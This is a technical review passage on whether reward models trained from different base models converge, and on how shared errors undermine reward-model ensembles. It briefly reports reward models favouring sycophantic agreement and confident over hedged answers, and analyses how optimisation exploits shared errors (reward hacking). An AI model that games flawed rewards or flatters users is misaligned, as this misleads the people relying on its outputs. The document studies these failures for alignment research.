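The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could train five reward models from each of two base models by different developers, such as a Llama and a Qwen model, using the same preference pairs and changing only the fine-tuning seed. They would then run every reward model on the same held-out responses, several per prompt, record the last hidden states, and subtract each prompt's average.

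They would also need to measure how similar the two base models were, because later training can leave the overall geometry of a model's representations almost unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) reports that CKA between language models before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer.

A rise in similarity could still come from the training procedure, as the compression in Puri and Prakash's models did. To check this, researchers can repeat the training with shuffled labels, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. Suppose the similarity is 0.40 between base models, 0.52 between reward models trained on real labels, and 0.50 between those trained on shuffled labels. Preference training then raised the similarity by 0.12, but only 0.02 of that depends on the preferences.

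Shuffled labels give a model nothing consistent to learn, so its hidden states may change less than they would in ordinary training. A third set of labels that follow an arbitrary rule, such as preferring the response with more commas, would be a control the models can learn.

The repeated seeds show how much the similarity between a Llama-based and a Qwen-based model varies by chance. They also give a realistic ceiling for that similarity. If two Llama-based models that differ only in their seed have a similarity of 0.90, we shouldn't expect a Llama-based and a Qwen-based model to exceed that.

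A measure of overall similarity could still miss the part of the hidden state that determines the score. In a model with 4,096 dimensions that all vary equally, a linear map could explain 99.98% of the total variance but none of the variance along the reward head's direction. To test that direction too, the researchers could fit a linear map from the Llama-based model's hidden states to the Qwen-based model's, as *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does for ordinary language models. They should then pass the mapped states for new prompts to the Qwen-based model's head and check whether it ranks the responses as it does when given that model's own hidden states.

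The same test needs a baseline from before preference training. If a map from the original Llama model works just as well, the training hasn't made the Llama-based model's hidden states any more useful for predicting the other model's rankings. If the map works better after training on real labels but not on shuffled ones, the preferences themselves have brought the two models closer together.

The experiment needs 30 training runs, one for each combination of two base models, five seeds and three kinds of labels. A university group could probably run it, since Le and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU-hours for all their experiments, which covered six datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

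## Evidence on convergence from language models in general

Every reward model starts as a language model, so two reward models may resemble each other simply because their base models did. Researchers have compared language models far more often than reward models, and their results give some idea of how similar models are before preference training. If language models become more alike as they improve, reward models built on them might too, regardless of the preference data.

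### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They expected convergence across architectures and training data, and even between language and vision models. Their evidence was that the better a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

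Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 image-caption pairs, with 204 pairings of a language model and a vision model. They measured the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision model. Correcting for chance similarity lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but it stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on neighbourhood relationships.

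In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairings, this overlap also remained after the correction for chance and generally rose with model size.

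They then required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links as well, by giving each link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
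|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter test lowers the scores, so it is more informative that the rise in similarity with model size also flattened for both measures. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

For reward models, agreement about neighbours isn't enough, since two models can share every neighbour and still rank responses in opposite orders.

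Both studies compared language models with image or video models. Two language models trained on much of the same web text could have considerably more in common.

### Comparing language models with each other

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Across 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reward models, because a reward head takes the last hidden state as input.

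These are raw CKA scores, though, so chance similarity could account for much of the higher score. Usama and Chang found that randomly initialised models had a higher CKA with each other (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), so by this measure training made the models less alike.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If models converge by representing reality correctly, we would expect them to be more similar on the problems they solve. This was true only in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to a correct answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. A reward model that judges mathematical answers might converge for the same reason, while one that judges advice or style might not.

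### Why separately trained models might be similar

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains convergence by assuming that texts have a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the upper levels and its expression in a particular language at the lower levels.

They tested this with pairs of artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, which expands into two symbols, then four, and so on until there are sixteen words. Both languages use the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower ones. A sentence and its translation therefore share their upper levels but have no words in common.

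The best possible next-word predictor for such a language first infers abstract symbols from the words so far, then works back down from those symbols to the next word. Only the middle of this computation involves content that the two languages share. Doshi and colleagues trained separate transformers on the two languages and found, as this predicts, that the models represented translated sentences most similarly in their middle layers. Similarity increased when the languages shared more levels. When a single model learnt both languages, similarity also increased with the amount of training data.

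The theory also distinguishes similar representations, which have the same shape, from aligned ones, which also encode the shared content along the same directions. To test for alignment, Doshi and colleagues trained one model on both languages, fitted a probe for an abstract symbol using sentences in the first language, and applied it to the second. Without training sentences that mixed the two languages, the model represented them similarly, but the probe did not work on the second. With mixing, the probe worked, and the amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the mixing rate.

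There is no reason to expect two language models trained separately from scratch to use the same coordinates, so a reward head trained on one shouldn't work on the other without a map between them. The theory also leaves open whether human preferences belong to the shared upper levels. A preference for "freedom" over "love" as an answer may not belong there, though the validity of a proof plausibly does.

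### Using one model's output layer on another's hidden states

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested whether a linear map plus a constant could let one language model's output layer use another's hidden states. Gorbett and Jana ran both models on the same 4,000 examples, matched their tokens by position in the text, and fitted a map from the source model's final hidden states to the target's. The source model then processed new prompts, and the target's unchanged output layer chose each next token from the mapped states.

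The table gives accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would yield 25%.

| Hidden states from | Output layer from | Accuracy | Source model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 68% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 36% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 270M | 49% | 58% |

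Accuracy depended mostly on the source model. Qwen's hidden states reached 68% accuracy with Llama's output layer, compared with 58% for Llama's own hidden states.

Writing whole responses was harder. Gorbett and Jana tried 34 combinations of source and target, and many produced incoherent text. Sources with fewer than 4 billion parameters did poorly. Among 23 combinations of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers split text in the same places. The good combinations matched on at least 67% of tokens, while the failures matched on at most 24%. Human raters gave the good combinations 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the better models used normally.

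A linear map should work at the last layer if the two models make similar predictions. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per token, which gives each token's log-probability up to a constant. We can remove the constant by subtracting the average row from every row. If models $A$ and $B$ have the same vocabulary and predict identical probabilities, then

$$U_A\mathbf{h}_A=U_B\mathbf{h}_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{h}_A=U_A^{+}U_B\,\mathbf{h}_B$$

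where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the adjusted matrices and $U_A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U_A$. (This requires the columns of $U_A$ to be linearly independent.) With about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, there are far more equations than unknowns, so identical predictions force the final hidden states to match up to a linear map. This also helps explain why the tokenizers matter so much.

The same argument is much weaker for reward models. Two reward models that agree on every score satisfy only one equation per response, $\mathbf{w}_A\cdot\mathbf{h}_A=\mathbf{w}_B\cdot\mathbf{h}_B+C(x)$, which leaves the other 4,095 dimensions of $\mathbf{h}_A$ unconstrained. If a linear map connected their final hidden states, much of that match could come from their earlier training on next-token prediction.

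Gorbett and Jana also tested maps between earlier layers of Qwen and Llama. Accuracy was 0% a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the networks, and they conclude that the models are compatible only in the last one or two layers. But they describe passing the mapped states to the target's output layer, which normally receives final hidden states. If the mapped states skipped the target's remaining layers, even a perfect map between middle layers could have failed.

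### Moving probes and steering directions

A later experiment had more success with middle layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each network, using 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They then used the maps to transfer two kinds of direction between models. A probe direction detects a concept such as truthfulness in a hidden state, while a steering direction changes the model's behaviour when researchers add it to the hidden state.

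The two kinds of direction need different maps. A steering direction $\delta$ is a shift in the hidden state, so it moves forwards from model $A$ to model $B$ as $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe computes a score from a hidden state, so using $A$'s probe in $B$ means first mapping $B$'s state back to $A$:

$$\text{score}=\mathbf{w}_A\cdot\big(M_{B\to A}\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{b}\big)$$

A linear reward head is a probe in this sense, so researchers would apply a Llama-based reward head to a Qwen model in the same way.

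For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Performance is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

The retention figures for probes make the loss look smaller than it is. If the target's own probe ranks 97% of pairs correctly and the transferred probe keeps 85% of that advantage over chance, the transferred probe ranks about 90% correctly, which is an error rate of 10% instead of 3%. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, mostly because steering transferred neither well nor badly. The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about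 truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text, so poor maps may account for some of the loss.

This is the best evidence here that models from different companies represent an evaluative concept in compatible ways. But truthfulness and sentiment are fairly easy cases, because most readers would agree about which answers are true and which reviews are positive. Preferences between two acceptable answers could transfer much less well.

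### Moral probes and "value neurons"

Moral concepts seem at first to transfer badly. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another language model divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict this division from the hidden state at the end of each step, and measured the error by KL divergence, where lower is better.

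| Prediction method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Baseline from the typical division at each step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe transferred from the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Equal points for every theory | 0.199 | 0.189 |

The transferred probes did worse than the baseline, which ignores the hidden state. They beat an equal division, but a probe could do that using only its constant term, by always predicting roughly the average division. Huang and colleagues also picked the best of 81 layers for each transfer.

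They conclude that the components specific to each model dominate, but they describe no map between the two models' hidden states. A probe from one model can run on the other because both have 8,192 dimensions, but their coordinates don't correspond. Doshi and colleagues would call this a test of alignment, and it would have failed even if the two representations had exactly the same shape. Repeating it with maps like those of Sadeghi and Becker would show whether the models represent moral theories in compatible ways.

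*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports the opposite result, that "value neurons" transfer across models. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for expected future reward, not a reference to human values. In this paper it means the chance that the model will solve the current problem. A "neuron" is a single coordinate of the hidden state.

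Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict success from the hidden state, then removed the coordinates with the smallest weights. The network predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the coordinates. Setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Doing the same to random coordinates made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues note that some of the top coordinates may just have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could damage the model for other reasons.

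In a test of transfer, the positions of value neurons in two models overlapped much more than would be expected by chance. But both models came from the same base, Qwen2.5 7B, and differed only in their later reinforcement learning, so the overlap shows that fine-tuning left these positions largely in place. Llama and Phi models also have value neurons, but this shows only that they too concentrate information about value in a few coordinates. Reward models with a common base might likewise share the positions of their most important coordinates, even if they learnt different preferences.

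### Preferences that become more alike with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel any preference for one position.

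They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving each outcome a mean and a variance. The formula is the same as in the variance-aware reward models of Fang and colleagues, so the choices again don't determine the utilities' overall scale. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on that scale.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had utilities more similar to one another. As scores rose, utilities also varied less among models with similar scores. The paper plots both trends but doesn't give a typical similarity for weak or strong models.

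Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because their pretraining data overlaps, but they didn't test this by varying the data. Developers also use similar data and methods after pretraining, so similar instruction tuning could produce the same trend.

The trend could even appear without any change in how far the models' preferences agree, because noise in the choices lowers the measured similarity. If two sets of utilities have the same reliability $\rho$ (the share of their variance that isn't noise), then

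$$r_{\text{observed}}=\rho\, r_{\text{true}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets. With a true correlation of 0.8, two small models with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of 0.40, and two large ones with a reliability of 0.95 would show 0.76. Smaller models did choose less consistently in this experiment. They had weaker preferences and were more likely to prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples. A small model that usually answers "A" would also look indifferent once the researchers averaged over both orders. Measuring each model's reliability would show how much of the convergence remains after a correction for noise.

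Consistent choices in one format may not reflect stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They acknowledge that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. A model that must answer "A" or "B" also has no way to express indifference.

Language models can also change their moral judgements easily when given an argument. Huang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen persuasive messages after they had judged moral scenarios, and the models reported changing their judgement in 94 of 120 cases. The experiment probably exaggerates how unstable the judgements are, because the 94 cases include partial changes and some of the messages were leading. One asked how the model would revise its judgement in light of an expert consensus. But the result shows that consistency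 across repeated questions, which Mazeika and colleagues measured, doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its judgement when given a counterargument.

### Converging utilities and diverging words

The utility results seem to conflict with those of Christian and colleagues, who found that the difference between Gemma and Llama over "Love" and "Freedom" generally widened as the models grew. Both can be true because the two measures respond to different things.

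A comparison of two models' rankings of 500 outcomes depends mostly on broad agreement. If the rankings differed only in the order of the top two outcomes, the models would agree on all but one of 124,750 pairs, and Kendall's tau would be 0.99998. They would still give different answers when asked for the single best thing. Most people would also agree about many of the outcomes on such a list, but the question of what is best has no right answer, and "Love" and "Freedom" are both good answers to it.

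The score for words, by contrast, depends on confidence as well as preference. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 40% and Llama gives it 20%, the score that Christian and colleagues used is −0.21. If larger versions of the models give it 80% and 40%, the ratio is the same but the score doubles to −0.42.

Greater decisiveness in larger models could therefore explain part of both trends. It would make their choices less noisy, so their utilities would look more similar. It would also concentrate their probability on favourite words, so the difference between those words would look larger.

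The two studies also used different questions and different sets of models, and neither measured what a reward model learns from a language model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating a reward model's scores as a language model's own values. If convergence among base models carried over to reward models, we would expect reward models built on larger base models to agree more. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, agreement between reward models from different pretraining runs did not clearly increase with size, though even the largest models may have been too small to show the effect.

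Researchers could test this with Gemma and Llama models of several sizes. They would fit utilities to each model's choices over the same outcomes, including some that set freedom and achievement against love and friendship, and repeat the questions to correct for noise. They would then train reward models from the same base models on identical preference data and have them score the same outcomes. If the noise-corrected utilities converged as model size increased but the reward models' rankings didn't, preference training would not be preserving the similarity among the base models.

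## When agreement reflects a shared target and when a shared error

Two reward models can agree about a response because both have learnt what people want, or because both have learnt the same error. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to change one possible cause of the agreement at a time, or find independent evidence of which response is better.

### Four causes of agreement

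Suppose a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model both prefer a long, confident answer to a short, hesitant one. The long answer may be better, in which case the models share a target. Or they may share an error. Both base models may have been trained on web text in which confident prose usually came from experts. Both reward models may have been trained on preference data in which the same kind of annotator favoured such answers. Or both may have learnt to predict the labels from length, an easy surface cue.

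These explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

| Cause of agreement | New pretraining text | New preference data | Responses rewritten to change only the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common target | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Scores barely move |
| Common pretraining text | Agreement falls | Agreement remains | Depends on what the text taught |
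| Common preference data | Agreement remains | Agreement falls | Depends on what the data taught |
| Common surface cue | Agreement remains if the new base model can detect the cue | Agreement falls if the new data don't reward the cue | All the models' scores move together |

The explanations can overlap, since a model has to learn a surface cue from somewhere. Rewriting the responses still helps because it tests for the cue directly, whatever its source.

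Some experiments have tried these changes. When Christian and colleagues trained different base models on identical preferences, the resulting reward models still favoured different words, so preference training had not given them a common target on that question. Gaebler and colleagues built a reward without human preference labels, and it agreed with released models about helpfulness and harmfulness, so that agreement doesn't depend on one preference dataset. It could still come from pretraining, because the language model that did the grading was probably trained on much of the same web text as the released models.

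That problem affects most such comparisons, because the training data for different models overlap so much. Even if models still agree after one dataset is replaced with another, both datasets may contain whatever caused the agreement.

The same agreement can be a shared target or a shared error, depending on what a developer wants. If annotators everywhere reward confident answers, reward models may all learn to reward confidence, whatever their seed or base model. That target would be stable across runs, but a developer who wants a chatbot to admit uncertainty would call it a shared error.

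### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose each model's score for a response is the sum of three independent parts: the response's true quality, an error that all the models share, and an error peculiar to that model. If their variances are $q$, $c$ and $u$, the correlation between two models' scores is

$$\frac{q+c}{q+c+u}$$

True quality and shared error raise the correlation between two reward models in the same way. If true quality accounts for 0.6 of the variance in each model's scores, shared error for 0.2 and independent error for 0.2, the models correlate at 0.8. They also correlate at 0.8 if true quality accounts for 0.2 and shared error for 0.6, but each model's correlation with true quality is then only 0.45, down from 0.77.

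Averaging several models removes their individual errors and leaves the shared one. If each of $m$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{m^2}\Big(m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}{m}$$

The first term adds up the models' own variances, and the second adds the covariance of every ordered pair. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is $0.68\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\sigma^2$ if their errors were independent. Five such models therefore reduce the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. Adding more models can't bring the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$, which is $0.6\sigma^2$ here.

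*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) works out how correlation affects accuracy when several models choose between two answers. Suppose each model's evidence for the right answer is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model alone is then right 84% of the time. Five independent models together are right 98.7% of the time, but five whose evidence correlates at 0.6 are right only 88.7% of the time, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise accuracy above 90.2%.

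Optimisation makes the remaining error more costly, because it searches for responses that the ensemble overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that when the ensemble picks the best of $K$ responses, its score overstates the winner's quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the average error, and the proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For the best of 64, the bound is $2.88\sigma$ with one model and $2.38\sigma$ with five models whose errors correlate at 0.6. With five independent models it would be $1.29\sigma$.

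### What disagreement cannot reveal

Developers can't observe a reward model's errors directly, but they can observe how far several models disagree. Under the same assumptions, and with the models' scores on a common scale, the expected disagreement (the average squared distance of each model's score from the ensemble's mean) is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{m-1}{m}\,(1-\rho)$$

In the example, disagreement accounts for $0.32\sigma^2$ of a model's error variance $\sigma^2$, and the other $0.68\sigma^2$ stays in the ensemble's average score. We can't calculate the error left in the average from the disagreement unless we already know the total.

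In a hypothetical example, two panels of five reward models both have individual errors with a variance of 0.4. The first panel has no shared error, while the second has a shared error with a variance of 0.6. Disagreement is 0.32 in both panels, so a developer who looked only at disagreement would trust them equally. But the variance of the average error is 0.08 in the first panel and 0.68 in the second.

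Reward models' scores alone can't show whether the models agree because they are accurate or because they share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves this by adding an arbitrary amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, five reward models that each overrate a flattering answer by two points give the same scores as five accurate models would if flattery really were worth two points. This may partly explain why Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among reward models built on the same base model predicted their errors so poorly.

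Telling a shared target from a shared error requires outside evidence of quality, and researchers often use a stronger model's scores for this. But any noise in those scores looks like an error that all the tested models share. If the stronger model underrates a response, every tested model seems to overrate it by the same amount. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve the problem, but they are difficult to find. In one comparison, scores by two learned judges from different model families had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

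Maths problems have checkable answers, so they allow a cleaner test. Panels of one to five scoring models chose among 32 answers that a very small language model had written to each problem. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overrated their choices less. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average in choosing correct answers. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little room to show a larger benefit.

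### Biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* provides the most direct evidence of shared errors in reward models themselves. The tests covered the three Skywork models and the model from Malik and colleagues described earlier, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. Every model showed every bias tested, but a bias is a shared error only if it pushes the models in the same direction.

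Reward models do not all share the same length bias. The researchers collected short correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. They then checked how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of about 184 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually preferred the correct answer when it was long. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Averaging old and new models would cancel some of this bias.

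The reversal also suggests that the earlier preference for length came mainly from preference data. Developers of the newer models had curated their preference data to remove the reward for length, and apparently overcorrected. However, the DeBERTa model also has a different architecture and much weaker overall performance.

The models' scoring of hesitant answers is a better candidate for a shared error. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. A well-calibrated scorer should rate a hesitant wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but all five models rated the confident one higher. When the hesitant answer was the correct one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The five models come from three developers and three families of base model, so a single training recipe or base model can't explain the result, but annotators' own dislike of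 hedging could.

The models also all tended to agree with users. In the sycophancy test described earlier, the DeBERTa model favoured the user's wrong answer 63% of the time, more often than any of the four newer models. The large difference in rates shows that training affects this tendency a good deal.

The results for the other two biases are more mixed. All five models favoured certain positions in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, but the newer models didn't all share that preference. To test whether the reward models preferred particular writing styles, the researchers measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some were positive and others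 negative, so a reward model could favour one language model's style and penalise another's.

The researchers could remove some of these biases from a trained reward model. For length, they took the difference between the average hidden states of long and short answers as the "length direction", then subtracted each hidden state's component along it. In the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar edits reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models and the position bias in some. Such edits didn't work for sycophancy, because an edit that made a model agree less with users who were wrong also made it agree less with users who were right.

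The same edit could measure how much of two models' agreement depends on a cue such as length. Researchers would remove the length direction from both models and recompute Kendall's tau between their rankings. If tau fell from 0.6 to 0.4, length or something entangled with it would explain a good part of the agreement. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

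The larger studies of shared errors cover ordinary language models, which answer questions instead of scoring responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being accurate.

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
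|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they will give the same answer 74% of the time if their accuracy is one standard deviation above average, and 52% of the time if it is one standard deviation below.

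Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, CAPA, takes the probability $c_{\text{obs}}$ that two models would choose the same option and compares it with $c_{\text{exp}}$, the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

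The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or about 0.65. If they agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different options count as fairly similar.

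Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers usually turn into reward models.

Some of this trend could come from the questions. Benchmark answer keys contain mistakes, and when two models both give the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, they appear to share an error. As models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining "errors" will be of this kind, so agreement on errors would rise even if the models had no faults in common. Questions with one especially tempting wrong option also raise agreement on errors.

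Kim and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to what a reward model does. They had twenty language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings of the same pairs to get each model's errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. But the human ratings are noisy, and subtracting the same noisy rating from both models' ratings makes their errors look more alike than they are, as happens with a single outside judge.

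Judging preferences is closer still. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge 1,000 items from each of three language-understanding datasets. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and a model counted as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges with the same value is then

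$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though independent judges would almost never all fail together. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. On preference pairs from RewardBench, $n_{\text{eff}}$ was 2.0. For human annotators on the three original datasets, it was between 4.0 and 5.8.

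Several judges would get hard items wrong even if they had nothing else in common. Kohli therefore simulated independent judges who found the same items hard, using disagreement among the 100 people to measure difficulty. The real panel was right on 72% of items and the simulated one on about 94%. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a language model, so difficulty may account for more.

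Groups of reward models with the same average correlation can also differ in how often every model fails at once. Suppose three reward models are each wrong on half of all comparisons, with no correlation between any two. If either none or exactly two are wrong on each comparison, they never all fail. If either exactly one or all three are wrong each time, they all fail on a quarter of the comparisons. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't distinguish such cases and gives an example from 67 language models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Voting can't solve such problems because no model gave the right answer, though the 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

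These results don't establish that reward models make the same mistakes. If a language model has learned a false claim, a reward model built on it may well reward responses that repeat the claim, but preference training could correct some of these errors. Researchers could test this on questions where two base models give the same wrong answer. They would build a reward model on each, then compare how often both reward models score that answer above the correct one with how often both score other wrong answers above it.

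### When disagreement is accurate

When people disagree about a response, reward models that disagree in the same proportions may describe their preferences better than models that all agree. The assumption so far, that disagreement between reward models means at least one of them is wrong, may not hold in these cases. Training a single reward model on labels from people who disagree can produce a ranking that no annotator holds, as in the earlier example of the blunt, gentle and evasive answers.

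*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models to reproduce the split. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators ranked the answers blunt, gentle, evasive and 40% ranked them gentle, evasive, blunt. Two reward models with those rankings and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce every split exactly. A single Bradley–Terry model can't, because it would have to score gentle far above evasive to match the unanimous preference between those two, and blunt above gentle to match the 60% who prefer blunt. It would then predict that almost everyone prefers blunt to evasive, when only 60% do.

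Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models an ensemble needs for an average squared calibration error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP. Their practical method is therefore approximate. It trains one reward model on the vote shares, then trains each new model on the remaining error, adjusting the ensemble's weights after each addition.

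They tested the method on four datasets, starting each reward model from Llama 3 8B. They also calculated the lowest error a single reward model can have if it casts one vote on each pair. If 70% of people prefer a response, the best such model votes for it and has a squared error of $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$. An ensemble in which two of three equally weighted models vote for it has an error of about 0.001. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than the single-model minimum on all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

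That limit somewhat understates what ordinary reward models can express. A Bradley–Terry model can express a 70% preference through the size of the gap between two scores, but the comparison counts only which response scores higher.

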